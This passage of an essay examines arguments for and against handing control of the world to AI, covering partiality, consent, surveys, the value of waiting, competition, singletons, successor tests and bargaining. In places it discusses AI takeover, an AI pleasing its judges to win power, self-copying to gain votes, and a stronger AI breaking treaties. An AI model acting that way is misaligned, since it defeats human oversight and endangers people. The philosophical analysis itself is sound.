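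The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that species is an arbitrary biological category. He imagines people discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, and he infers that species was never what they cared about. Grau replies that they would go on regarding their silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. This is a good answer to Savulescu, but if chemistry doesn't decide who is human, an AI that had grown up among people and shared their lives might one day count as human too, and loyalty to humanity would then protect it.

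Williams ends with a story about aliens, wiser and better than people, who conclude that removing humans, or at least human prejudices, would improve the universe. He asks readers which side they are on. He sides with humanity, and thinks that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already have. Singer replies that he would be "on the side that does what is right", even against his own species. But he finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (Speaking of Research, 2011) argues that truly moral aliens would adopt a rule of non-interference, as human explorers do in many science fiction stories. If so, people would have reason to doubt the goodness of an AI that proposed to remove humanity against humanity's will.

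In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery (2025) makes a simpler appeal to partiality. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She doesn't think other people should prefer her family to theirs, but she expects most of them to want the right to prefer their own, and to want the human species to survive.

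She calls this preference hardwired. One of her readers answered that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to restrain it. A second reader thought the comparison unfair, because the urge to hurt people undermines our other aims and love of one's own kind need not. The first reader replied that favoring his own kind would undermine his other aims, since he also wants a world with many kinds of happy minds. He is right that having an impulse does not justify it, but most people who reflect on their love for their families approve of it, and few approve of wanting to hurt their opponents.

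Panickssery objects to AI replacing humans, but she accepts very large changes, including some value drift, as long as nobody is replaced. She is glad that apes evolved into humans. She would feel differently if chimpanzees had farmed llamas for meat and the llamas had become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. She might edit her own genes one by one until she became like one of her distant descendants, if she could reflect on and endorse each step.

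### Keeping what already exists

People may also want to keep something because it already exists and is valuable. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that anyone who values a thing has a reason to keep that very thing, even if destroying it would make room for something somewhat better. Few museum directors, for example, would burn a Vermeer to get a slightly finer painting. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would replace a valuable thing whenever something better was available.

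Cohen thought that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, and that it does not protect injustice, which has no value to conserve. It is therefore a strong but not decisive reason to preserve humanity.

One could object that Cohen's reasoning is biased towards whatever happens to exist, since it would protect machines against us if they had come first. Cohen could accept that implication without contradiction. A father who loves his daughter would have loved a different child if he had had one, but he still has no reason to exchange her for another child.

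Some critics of successionism make a similar point with a thought experiment. A visitor tells a woman walking in a forest that plastic plants and drones could be greener and livelier than a real forest. She prefers real plants, so he asks what she likes about them. Whenever she names something, such as the smell or the rustling, he promises a plastic version with more of it. Most people suspect that he would leave out something neither of them had thought to mention. People may be even less able to list everything they value in human life.

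A successionist can fairly answer that plastic is a poor choice of improvement. A better example would be a forest with trees as tall as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, fruit on the branches, fireflies at night, no mosquitoes and bears that never attack. Many people would love it. People have also already changed existing forests. Loggers have cut about 96 percent of the old-growth redwoods on America's west coast, and someone who refuses all deliberate change would have to refuse to restore them.

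This answer shows that people can improve what they value, but it is a much weaker argument for replacing humanity. Someone who loves the better forest may still want to keep the old ones, for variety. The walker also remains to enjoy the new forest, and to object if it disappoints her. If AI replaced humanity, nobody who had valued the old world would remain to judge whether the exchange was good.

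Ball opposes handing over control and bases his case for human primacy on the past. He says humans came up out of the mud, discovered morality and law, and made music and history. He regards people alive today as stewards of that inheritance, but concedes that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are, in some sense, heirs as well.

An eighteenth-century duke could also have defended his privileges by pointing to what his ancestors had built. A family's past explains why it loves an estate, but it does not entitle the family to rule everyone who lives there. Ball has a stronger argument, which is that a neighbour's better judgement does not take away his own standing as a citizen. That standing does not depend on ancestors, since an immigrant who arrived last year can have it. But Ball attributes it to people partly because their lives can go well or badly, and the same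 might one day be true of some AI systems.

### Killing, ruling and consent

AI systems could replace humanity by exterminating it. That would kill about eight billion people, and most moral views forbid killing people to make room for others.

One argument denies this, at least for animals. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen claimed that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it there would be no pigs. On this view, killing a pig does no overall harm if another pig with an equally good life takes its place. In *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Singer applies the argument to people. He imagines a society that rears human clones for their organs and uses the money from each generation to rear the next. By Stephen's reasoning, the clones benefit from the trade, since they would not otherwise exist. Singer thinks only a speciesist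 could accept the argument for pigs and reject it for clones.

Most people would reject the clone farms, so they cannot consistently say that happy AI systems would make up for killing humans. Of all the arguments for putting humans first, this one comes closest to justifying a veto. But it is an argument against killing by anyone, and it would also apply to killing AI systems if they had plans for their own future and could value it.

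Under Shiller's proposal, nobody dies early and each generation has fewer children. Whether that would violate anyone's rights depends on how voluntary it was. A reader of Panickssery's post suggested that most people might eventually regard having a child without genetic or other enhancements as child abuse, because the child would suffer more than necessary. Parents who disagreed might then no longer be free to have children like themselves.

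A handover of control could violate people's rights without killing anyone. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in a civilisation that AI directs, or when most of humanity would have agreed to live in one. Scott Alexander's condition for a handover is that we have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. But "our" could mean a company's staff, a national electorate or everyone on Earth, and a person in Lagos has no reason to accept a handover because a laboratory in San Francisco is satisfied.

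Consent can't require everyone to say yes, however. Nobody held a worldwide vote on steam engines or the internet, and most people never consented to the government they live under. If a handover required unanimous agreement, a single person could block it for everyone, including patients who might die without the medicines it would bring.

A handover of control may have to meet a higher standard than other decisions. People put up with losing an election partly because they can win the next one, and a country that regrets a law can repeal it. A permanent transfer of control would take that remedy away from both sides and their children. The harder a decision is to reverse, the weaker a small group's claim to make it for everyone else.

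### What the public says

The best-known surveys suggest that a majority of Americans would not agree to a handover, although their questions are about building powerful AI, not living under it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent includes people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe, and few respondents would want to reject a condition like "proven safe and controllable".

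*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports on three rounds of a nationally representative American survey, one in 2021 and two in 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In the 2023 data, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. Yet 71 percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respectful treatment, and 38 percent supported legal rights for it. Many respondents must therefore have wanted to ban sentient AI but also to treat it well if it came to exist. Those views are consistent with each other, but they don't fit the idea that AI is a mere tool or the idea that it should inherit the Earth.

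In an older study closer to the question of replacement, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 members of the British and American public and British students. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but most did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. They seemed to be thinking mainly about the deaths. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, more participants judged extinction uniquely bad. This suggests that many people would object to a peaceful extinction too, though the researchers did not ask about one in which happy machines succeeded humanity.

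All this evidence is from Britain and the United States, and most of the world's people live elsewhere. The surveys were also conducted before the events of 2026, which may have changed opinions in either direction. The surveys make it hard to claim that the public has already consented to a handover, but they cannot show that it never will.

### What waiting is worth

Someone who rejects every argument so far and cares only about how good the future is may still want humans to keep control for now. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, a universe containing only AI would have nobody in it to enjoy anything. Humans who keep control can still hand it over later, but if they hand it over and die out, nobody can reverse the mistake.

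Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 75 percent chance that today's kind of AI can have experiences and, if it can, an 80 percent chance that AI systems in charge of the world would have good lives. Handing over control now would then have a 60 percent chance (75% × 80%) of producing a valuable future. After some decades of research, people might be much better at choosing which systems to trust, and each chance might rise to about 95 percent, making the overall chance about 90 percent.

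Let V be the value of a future that goes well, and suppose that failure is worth nothing. If waiting costs a fraction c of that value, perhaps because good things start later, the two options are worth:

Handover now: 0.6 × V

Waiting: 0.9 × (1 − c) × V

Waiting is better if 0.9(1 − c) is greater than 0.6, which means c must be less than one third. If a bad outcome were worse than nothing, because the AI systems suffered, the case for waiting would be stronger. For example, if failure were as bad as success is good, waiting would be better if c were less than two thirds.

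The loss from delay may be far below a third for anyone who thinks mainly about the distant future. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that, as the universe expands, each year of delay loses only about one part in five billion of the galaxies we could reach. At that rate, waiting a century would lose about one part in fifty million.

People alive today could lose much more by waiting. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7 percent of those now living would die during a ten-year wait. Suppose that a successful handover would quickly end death from disease and old age, that a failed one would kill everyone, and that waiting ten years would raise the chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. An average person's chance of surviving would be 60 percent with a handover now and about 84 percent with the wait (93% × 90%). But an 85-year-old has only about a one in four chance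 of living another ten years, so waiting would cut her chance from 60 percent to about 23 percent. She would have a strong personal reason to want the handover now, though a weaker one if medicine could advance quickly with humans still in charge.

The argument also assumes that people would learn something while they waited. Shiller concedes that we may never know whether artificial minds feel anything. If the chance that they do stayed at 75 percent forever, and only the other figure rose to 95 percent, the overall chance would reach about 71 percent. Waiting would then be worth at most about 16 percent of the future's value. If neither figure rose, someone who had to choose between handing over control now and later would be wrong to wait if waiting lost any of that value.

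Waiting also gives rival countries a chance to hand control to their own AI systems first. How much this matters depends on how much worse the rival's handover would be. The table assumes that waiting has no other downside and would raise the chance of a valuable future from 60 to 90 percent if no rival acted first.

| Chance that the rival's handover goes well | Waiting is better if the chance of the rival acting first is below |
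| --- | --- |
| 60% | 100% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 33% |

If a rival's AI systems are as likely to turn out well as a country's own, the country has no reason to race, because waiting can do no worse than handing over control now, even if the rival is almost certain to go first. A country should hurry only if it thinks that the rival's handover would be considerably worse than its own and that the rival is likely to go ahead. Governments tend to believe the worst of their rivals on both points. A rival that reasons the same way will hurry because the first country is hurrying, and both will then accept a 60 percent chance of a good outcome when they could have had a 90 percent chance by waiting.

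Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want a handover, but it cannot justify human control forever. If research someday established that a particular kind of AI had wonderful lives and would govern wisely, this argument for delay would no longer apply.

### Machines that live better than we do

Human primacy is hardest to defend if that research succeeds and AI systems turn out to be conscious and much happier than people. Savulescu accepts that we might then have reason to save or create such "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human species. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, draws a milder conclusion. He expects even AI systems that do not share our goals to be conscious and to understand human moral ideas, so he considers it largely arbitrary to put human values above theirs. He would include them in the legal system and give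 them some control over the future, just as he would give some control to human children whose values differed from his.

Human survival is easier to defend than human control. Happy people have no right to kill unhappy people to take their houses, and it is hard to see why happy machines should have that right. Greater intelligence would not give it to them either. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes Singer's view that human equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a claim that they have equal abilities. A gifted child's toothache deserves no more attention than another child's. The principle that critics use against speciesism therefore also protects humans from more intelligent machines.

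But equal consideration alone would not guarantee human survival. If land and energy were scarce, the interests of a trillion AI systems could outweigh those of a few billion people, even if every individual counted equally. Humans would also need rights that the majority could not override for its own benefit, such as a right not to be killed and a right to enough resources to live on. AI systems as capable as successionists expect could grant these rights without giving up much.

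Human control is much harder to defend in this case. If eight billion humans shared the world with 80 billion conscious AI systems and each had one vote, humans would have about 9 percent of the votes. Permanent human rule would look like the duke's rule over his tenants. But ordinary democracy would not be fair to humans either, because if every copy of an AI had a vote, an AI could gain a majority overnight by copying itself.

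People might insist on keeping control to protect themselves, because rights give little protection to those who cannot enforce them. But the same argument applies to AI systems, since humans might switch them off. Partiality doesn't settle who should have control either, because if humans may favour their own kind, AI systems may presumably favour theirs.

Humans and AI could coexist without either ruling the other. Grau notes that Williams, in an earlier book, considered whether humans should form a confederation with aliens or sign a non-aggression pact. Under a similar agreement with AI, humans could govern their own affairs on part of the Earth without claiming authority over anyone else. Such an agreement would preserve self-government but not human primacy. It would last only while the stronger side kept its word, or while humans had enough power to deter the other side from breaking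 it.

Humans have a much stronger claim to decide whether control passes to advanced AI systems before those systems exist than afterward. A couple who choose not to have a sixth child wrong nobody, because that child never exists, but if they have the child, they cannot justly permanently deny it a vote because its five siblings were born first.

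## Other ways to decide on a transfer of control

Even if humans have the right to decide whether control passes to advanced AI, they may decide badly. A defender of competition can therefore drop the claim that winners deserve to rule and argue instead that competition is the best procedure people have, because nobody knows enough to choose well in advance.

### Competition as a way of finding things out

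The economist Friedrich Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a lecture he first gave in 1968, points out that nobody would hold a race, an exam or a poetry contest if they already knew who would win. People hold contests to learn facts that would otherwise stay hidden. In an economy, those facts are scattered among millions of people. A joiner may discover that she can make excellent violin cases only when their high price leads her to try, so she could not have reported the skill to a ministry beforehand. A planner can use only what they know, and everyone has to serve the planner's aims. Hayek also insists on comparing markets with other methods people could actually use, not with the choices of an all-knowing mind.

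For AI, this suggests letting many countries and companies try different ways of living with it and copy what works. If one authority chose wrongly for everyone, people would have no better example elsewhere to help them see the mistake.

Suppose that a world authority picks one AI policy, which has a 60 percent chance of working. If five countries instead pick policies independently, each with the same chance, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.4⁵), and the other countries can copy it. But suppose that each attempt also carries a 5 percent risk of a disaster that kills everyone, including people in countries that took no part. Five attempts then carry a risk of about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Trial and error therefore works well only if the damage from a failed attempt stays local, so that other countries can learn from it.

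The errors Hayek has in mind are harmless ones, such as a café that opens in the wrong street, closes, and gives up its lease to somebody else. He also says that competition improves people's prospects in general without guaranteeing that any particular person will benefit. A weaver who loses her job to a machine may find another job and buy cheaper clothes, but if AI systems replaced humans altogether, no human would be left to benefit. Hayek also assumes private property and the rule of law, so his argument does not support unrestricted competition.

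Hayek describes competition as "impersonal coercion", because people whose income depends on the market have to imitate whoever finds a better method. He sees this as an advantage because it spreads improvements that no command could. The same pressure drives the gradual handover that Ball describes. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013), a reappraisal of Hayek's work, argues that competition to innovate is ambiguous because nobody can predict its consequences. Leaded petrol, for instance, spread in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking, and it poisoned people for decades. Governments eventually banned it, which they could do because they were still in charge.

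Richard Sutton also favours decentralisation. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a conference in Edmonton in 2025 that calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals are "eerily similar" to calls for control over people, such as tariffs and limits on speech. He thinks fear drives both. His alternative is "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

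Cooperation is a stricter standard than competition, as is Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary. Sutton also admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperation. When strangers cooperate, a central authority has often helped. People buy from sellers they will never meet partly because courts and card companies can get their money back if they are cheated. Decentralised cooperation may therefore need some of the central control that Sutton dislikes.

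### One authority that restrains selection

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition between advanced minds could eliminate everything people value. Bostrom imagines that people can copy their minds into computers. One of these uploaded people stops doing her own arithmetic because she can rent a better arithmetic module. Later she rents modules to choose her words, manage her money and finally make her personal decisions. People who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy may consist of modules trading with each other. It would be more intricate than anything on Earth today but might contain no conscious beings, in which case it would be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society.

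In a second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because time spent on love, games or music lowers their output. Bostrom doubts that music would survive as a display of talent, as the peacock's tail survives as a display of health, because advanced minds could prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them. Bankers already prefer a bank statement to a Rolex as evidence of wealth.

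Uploaded minds could also copy themselves much faster than people have children. A population that doubled every day would grow about a billionfold in a month. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until the minds could barely afford to make more copies.

Evolution has produced consciousness, science and art, and an optimist might expect it to continue producing good things. Bostrom answers that people would look back on a successful past even if that success had been very unlikely. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it arose, everyone able to wonder about it would still live on one of the others.

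He does not think that people could prevent joyless competitors from arising. Even if minds were copied perfectly, unexpected kinds would arise through learning and new combinations of modules, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to get ahead. He would rather change which traits give an advantage. A government could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that still enjoy their lives. The tax need not eliminate the modules, since they might make everybody richer.

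But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not, just as it would if it alone imposed a levy. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

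A singleton could decide whether to hand control to AI by any standard it liked, and without rivals it could take its time. Bostrom thinks it could also allow experiments and step in if they went badly. But nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he had conceded in the earlier paper that one might make oppression global and permanent. Evolution favored bodies that restrained their own cells over bodies that did not, but a singleton has no competitors that could replace it if it went wrong. If the singleton were itself a superintelligent machine, creating it would already transfer control to AI.

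### Thinking while machines compete

Some AI safety researchers would let competition continue but stop it from shaping what people come to want. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. Each could have an AI system earn money and provide protection while Alice and Bob spent years thinking and talking. Once they knew what they wanted, each would tell their AI system how to use what it had gained. They could instead agree to stop competing while they settled their disagreements, but each would then have to give up any economic growth that might bring an advantage later.

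Under this plan, humans decide, perhaps over generations, and hand over responsibility only when they trust an AI's judgement more than their own. Until then, they can change their minds. The plan requires AI systems that faithfully serve their owners. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, people who delegate to them will instead get a future that reflects whichever values are easiest to build into a successful AI.

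Even if the AI systems were faithful, competition would affect Alice and Bob's thinking. Bob's AI might find arguments that changed Alice's mind whether or not they were sound, and she could not refuse to hear any arguments without ending the discussion. Delay would also change their bargaining positions. While neither knows who will win, both have reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser well. If they are still talking when Bob's AI owns nearly everything, Bob has much less reason to make that promise.

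Critics also ask whether people would reason well without competition. The habits of argument that Europeans developed during the Enlightenment spread partly through conquest, and partly because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich as Europe. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift the way clothing fashions do, because people whose AI systems kept them safe and rich whatever they believed would rarely suffer for their mistakes.

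The researcher who proposed the plan is scared of losing this check, but sees little evidence that societies go backwards permanently. He guesses that poor deliberation might lose 20 percent of the future's potential value, and that competition could reduce that loss by about 5 percentage points. A critic puts the loss well above 50 percent. Neither has data, so the figures mainly show how much informed people disagree. Countries could keep some of the discipline of competition without the wars by competing to be good places to live.

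Another problem with competition is that it may favor AI systems that place no requirements on their successors. An AI that must go on serving Alice has to check that each improved version of itself will serve her too, while an AI that accepts any powerful successor can skip the checks. Suppose two such systems start with equal resources. The one that skips the checks doubles its resources with each generation, while the other, slowed by its checks, multiplies them by 1.9. After 45 generations, the first has ten times as much as the second. As a loose parallel, the British Empire lost its American colonies, but their later success helped spread English around the world.

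Carelessness is also risky, since a successor may turn on its maker. If carelessness is still an advantage overall, Alice's AI must either fall behind or stop serving her wishes. People who expect this see less point in binding AI to human wishes forever, and would rather ensure that the AI systems that eventually take over are good in themselves.

### Tests for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella wants humanity to make way only for a "worthy successor". In the article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he calls creating one the "moral aim" of advanced AI. He has said that the successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and create new kinds of experience.

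In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, if there were many distinct individuals, and if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Millions of copies of GPT already run at once, but he is unsure whether a society of them would resemble a nation or a hive mind. He also notes that even a machine that cared only about paperclips would study physics to make more of them, though it might have no use for music.

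Both lists include consciousness, which is the hardest trait to check. Alexander observes that current AI has nothing like the brain waves that seem closely linked to consciousness in people, and that nobody knows whether an artificial mind would need them. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Autopoiesis raises a different problem, because a mind that keeps developing may lose the qualities that people approved it for.

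Nobody has settled who would judge the AI. Faggella has discussed posthuman minds with researchers and philosophers in thirty episodes of a series for The Trajectory, but a verdict on humanity's behalf cannot come from interviews. His test is whether "you would gladly prefer" the AI to determine the future, but it is unclear who "you" are, just as it is unclear who "our" refers to in Alexander's condition that we be satisfied. The AI could also influence the result, because if it wanted power it would have strong reason to please its judges, as El and Zou's models learned to please their audience.

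Repeated testing increases the chance that an unworthy AI will be given control. Suppose a test correctly rejects an unworthy AI 95 percent of the time. If companies submit 20 unworthy systems and the test's errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). Giving control to that system may be permanent, even if people refused all the others.

Judges could reduce the risk by requiring several different tests, or by giving the AI limited powers first, such as running one city for a year. A trial would provide real evidence, and people could take back control if it went badly. But it would not show how the AI would behave once people could no longer take back control.

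### Competition within rules

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary paperclip-making AI, Carlsmith looks for guidance in the rules that already let people with different values share a country. He imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and stack boxes of paperclips in their garages. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. Carlsmith thinks AI systems with odd tastes may deserve the same tolerance if they respect other people's lives, property and government. He does not extend this tolerance to everything done in private, since parents may not torture a child even at home, and he would give digital minds the same protection.

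In a second version, the sect is smarter and works harder than everyone else, and it legally becomes the most powerful group on Earth. Others keep ample, secure property, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it sharply from murder or conquest because it is more like losing a race to settle empty land. He does not think it would justify violence in the same way.

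Under rules like these, nobody makes a single decision to transfer control. People and AI systems run their own affairs, the law governs the matters they share, and power shifts through trades and votes. People can repeal a bad law, but they can't easily reverse decades of lawful gains in wealth without breaking the rules that protect everyone's property.

AI systems would also have a say. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, once proposed that a superintelligent AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith asks why only humanity should count if the world already contains AI systems with moral standing. Excluding them because they are not human would be speciesism, and if having values different from ours were the reason, many humans could be excluded too.

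Such rules have much of their practical value among parties of roughly equal power. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that wanting different things isn't enough to make rational rivals go to war, because war harms both sides and they would usually do better to settle beforehand. But the terms of the settlement depend on who would be likely to win. Suppose humans and AI systems dispute 100 units of land, the winner of a war would take everything, and each side would suffer losses equal to 10 units. If humans have a 50 percent chance of winning, war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to each side, so both prefer any settlement that gives humans between 40 and 60. If humans have a 1 percent chance, war is worth −9 to them and 89 to the AI systems. The AI systems then have no reason to concede more than 11 units, and humans would do worse by fighting than by accepting nothing.

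An earlier treaty may not help. Humans might secure half the land while each side had an even chance of winning a war, but once the humans' chance fell to 1 percent, the AI systems could expect 89 units from a war and only 50 from keeping the treaty.

The stronger side might keep the rules anyway. Carlsmith points out that a decent person who woke up among weaker aliens would not kill them all just because their values differed, and some AI systems might be similarly decent. Separate AI systems might also want courts and property rights to protect them from one another, and they might hesitate to rob humans because it would set a precedent. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove it by letting others inspect them. If so, the best time to negotiate would be before either side becomes much stronger. Carlsmith thinks humans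 and AI systems may have comparable power at some crucial stages, and that a fair offer then could give AI systems a reason to cooperate.

He also admits that the rules would not be enough to make the future good. Conscious beings might gradually lose their property through legal transactions and die out, leaving a world without love or joy. Bostrom's society of unconscious modules could come about in this way.

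### What would restrain rivals

| Procedure | Who decides | Can people reverse it? | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted competition | Nobody; the most competitive systems prevail | Only while humans still have enough power | The winning traits may be ones nobody values |
| Singleton | Whoever controls the world authority | Only if the authority agrees | Its errors or oppression become permanent |
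| Reflection kept apart from rivalry | People, while AI systems compete for them | Yes, until they hand over control | Disloyal AI, manipulation or worse reasoning |
| Handover by criteria | Judges whom nobody has yet chosen | Usually not after the handover | An unworthy AI passes the test |
| Competition within rules | People and AI systems, through law and trade | Laws yes; shifts in wealth and power with difficulty | The stronger side breaks the rules, or what people value dies out legally |

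Every alternative to unrestricted competition needs a way to restrain rivals who would rather race ahead. Judges who reject an AI, for example, achieve little if the company can release it anyway. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future". Competition has already produced changes that no one chose, such as farming. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future, and finds it hard to see how people could prevent one without at least one of these.

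The voluntary agreements of 2026 fall far short of a world government or strong coordination. A defensive advantage would require much less agreement than either. If a country could use few resources to protect itself from neighbours that had handed all control to AI, it could remain under human control even while they grew richer. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will make defence easier than attack, since it could help engineers repair vulnerable software but also help terrorists design new diseases. If it did make defence easier, Hayek's method would become much safer, because countries could try different arrangements with AI without one country's mistake ruining the rest.
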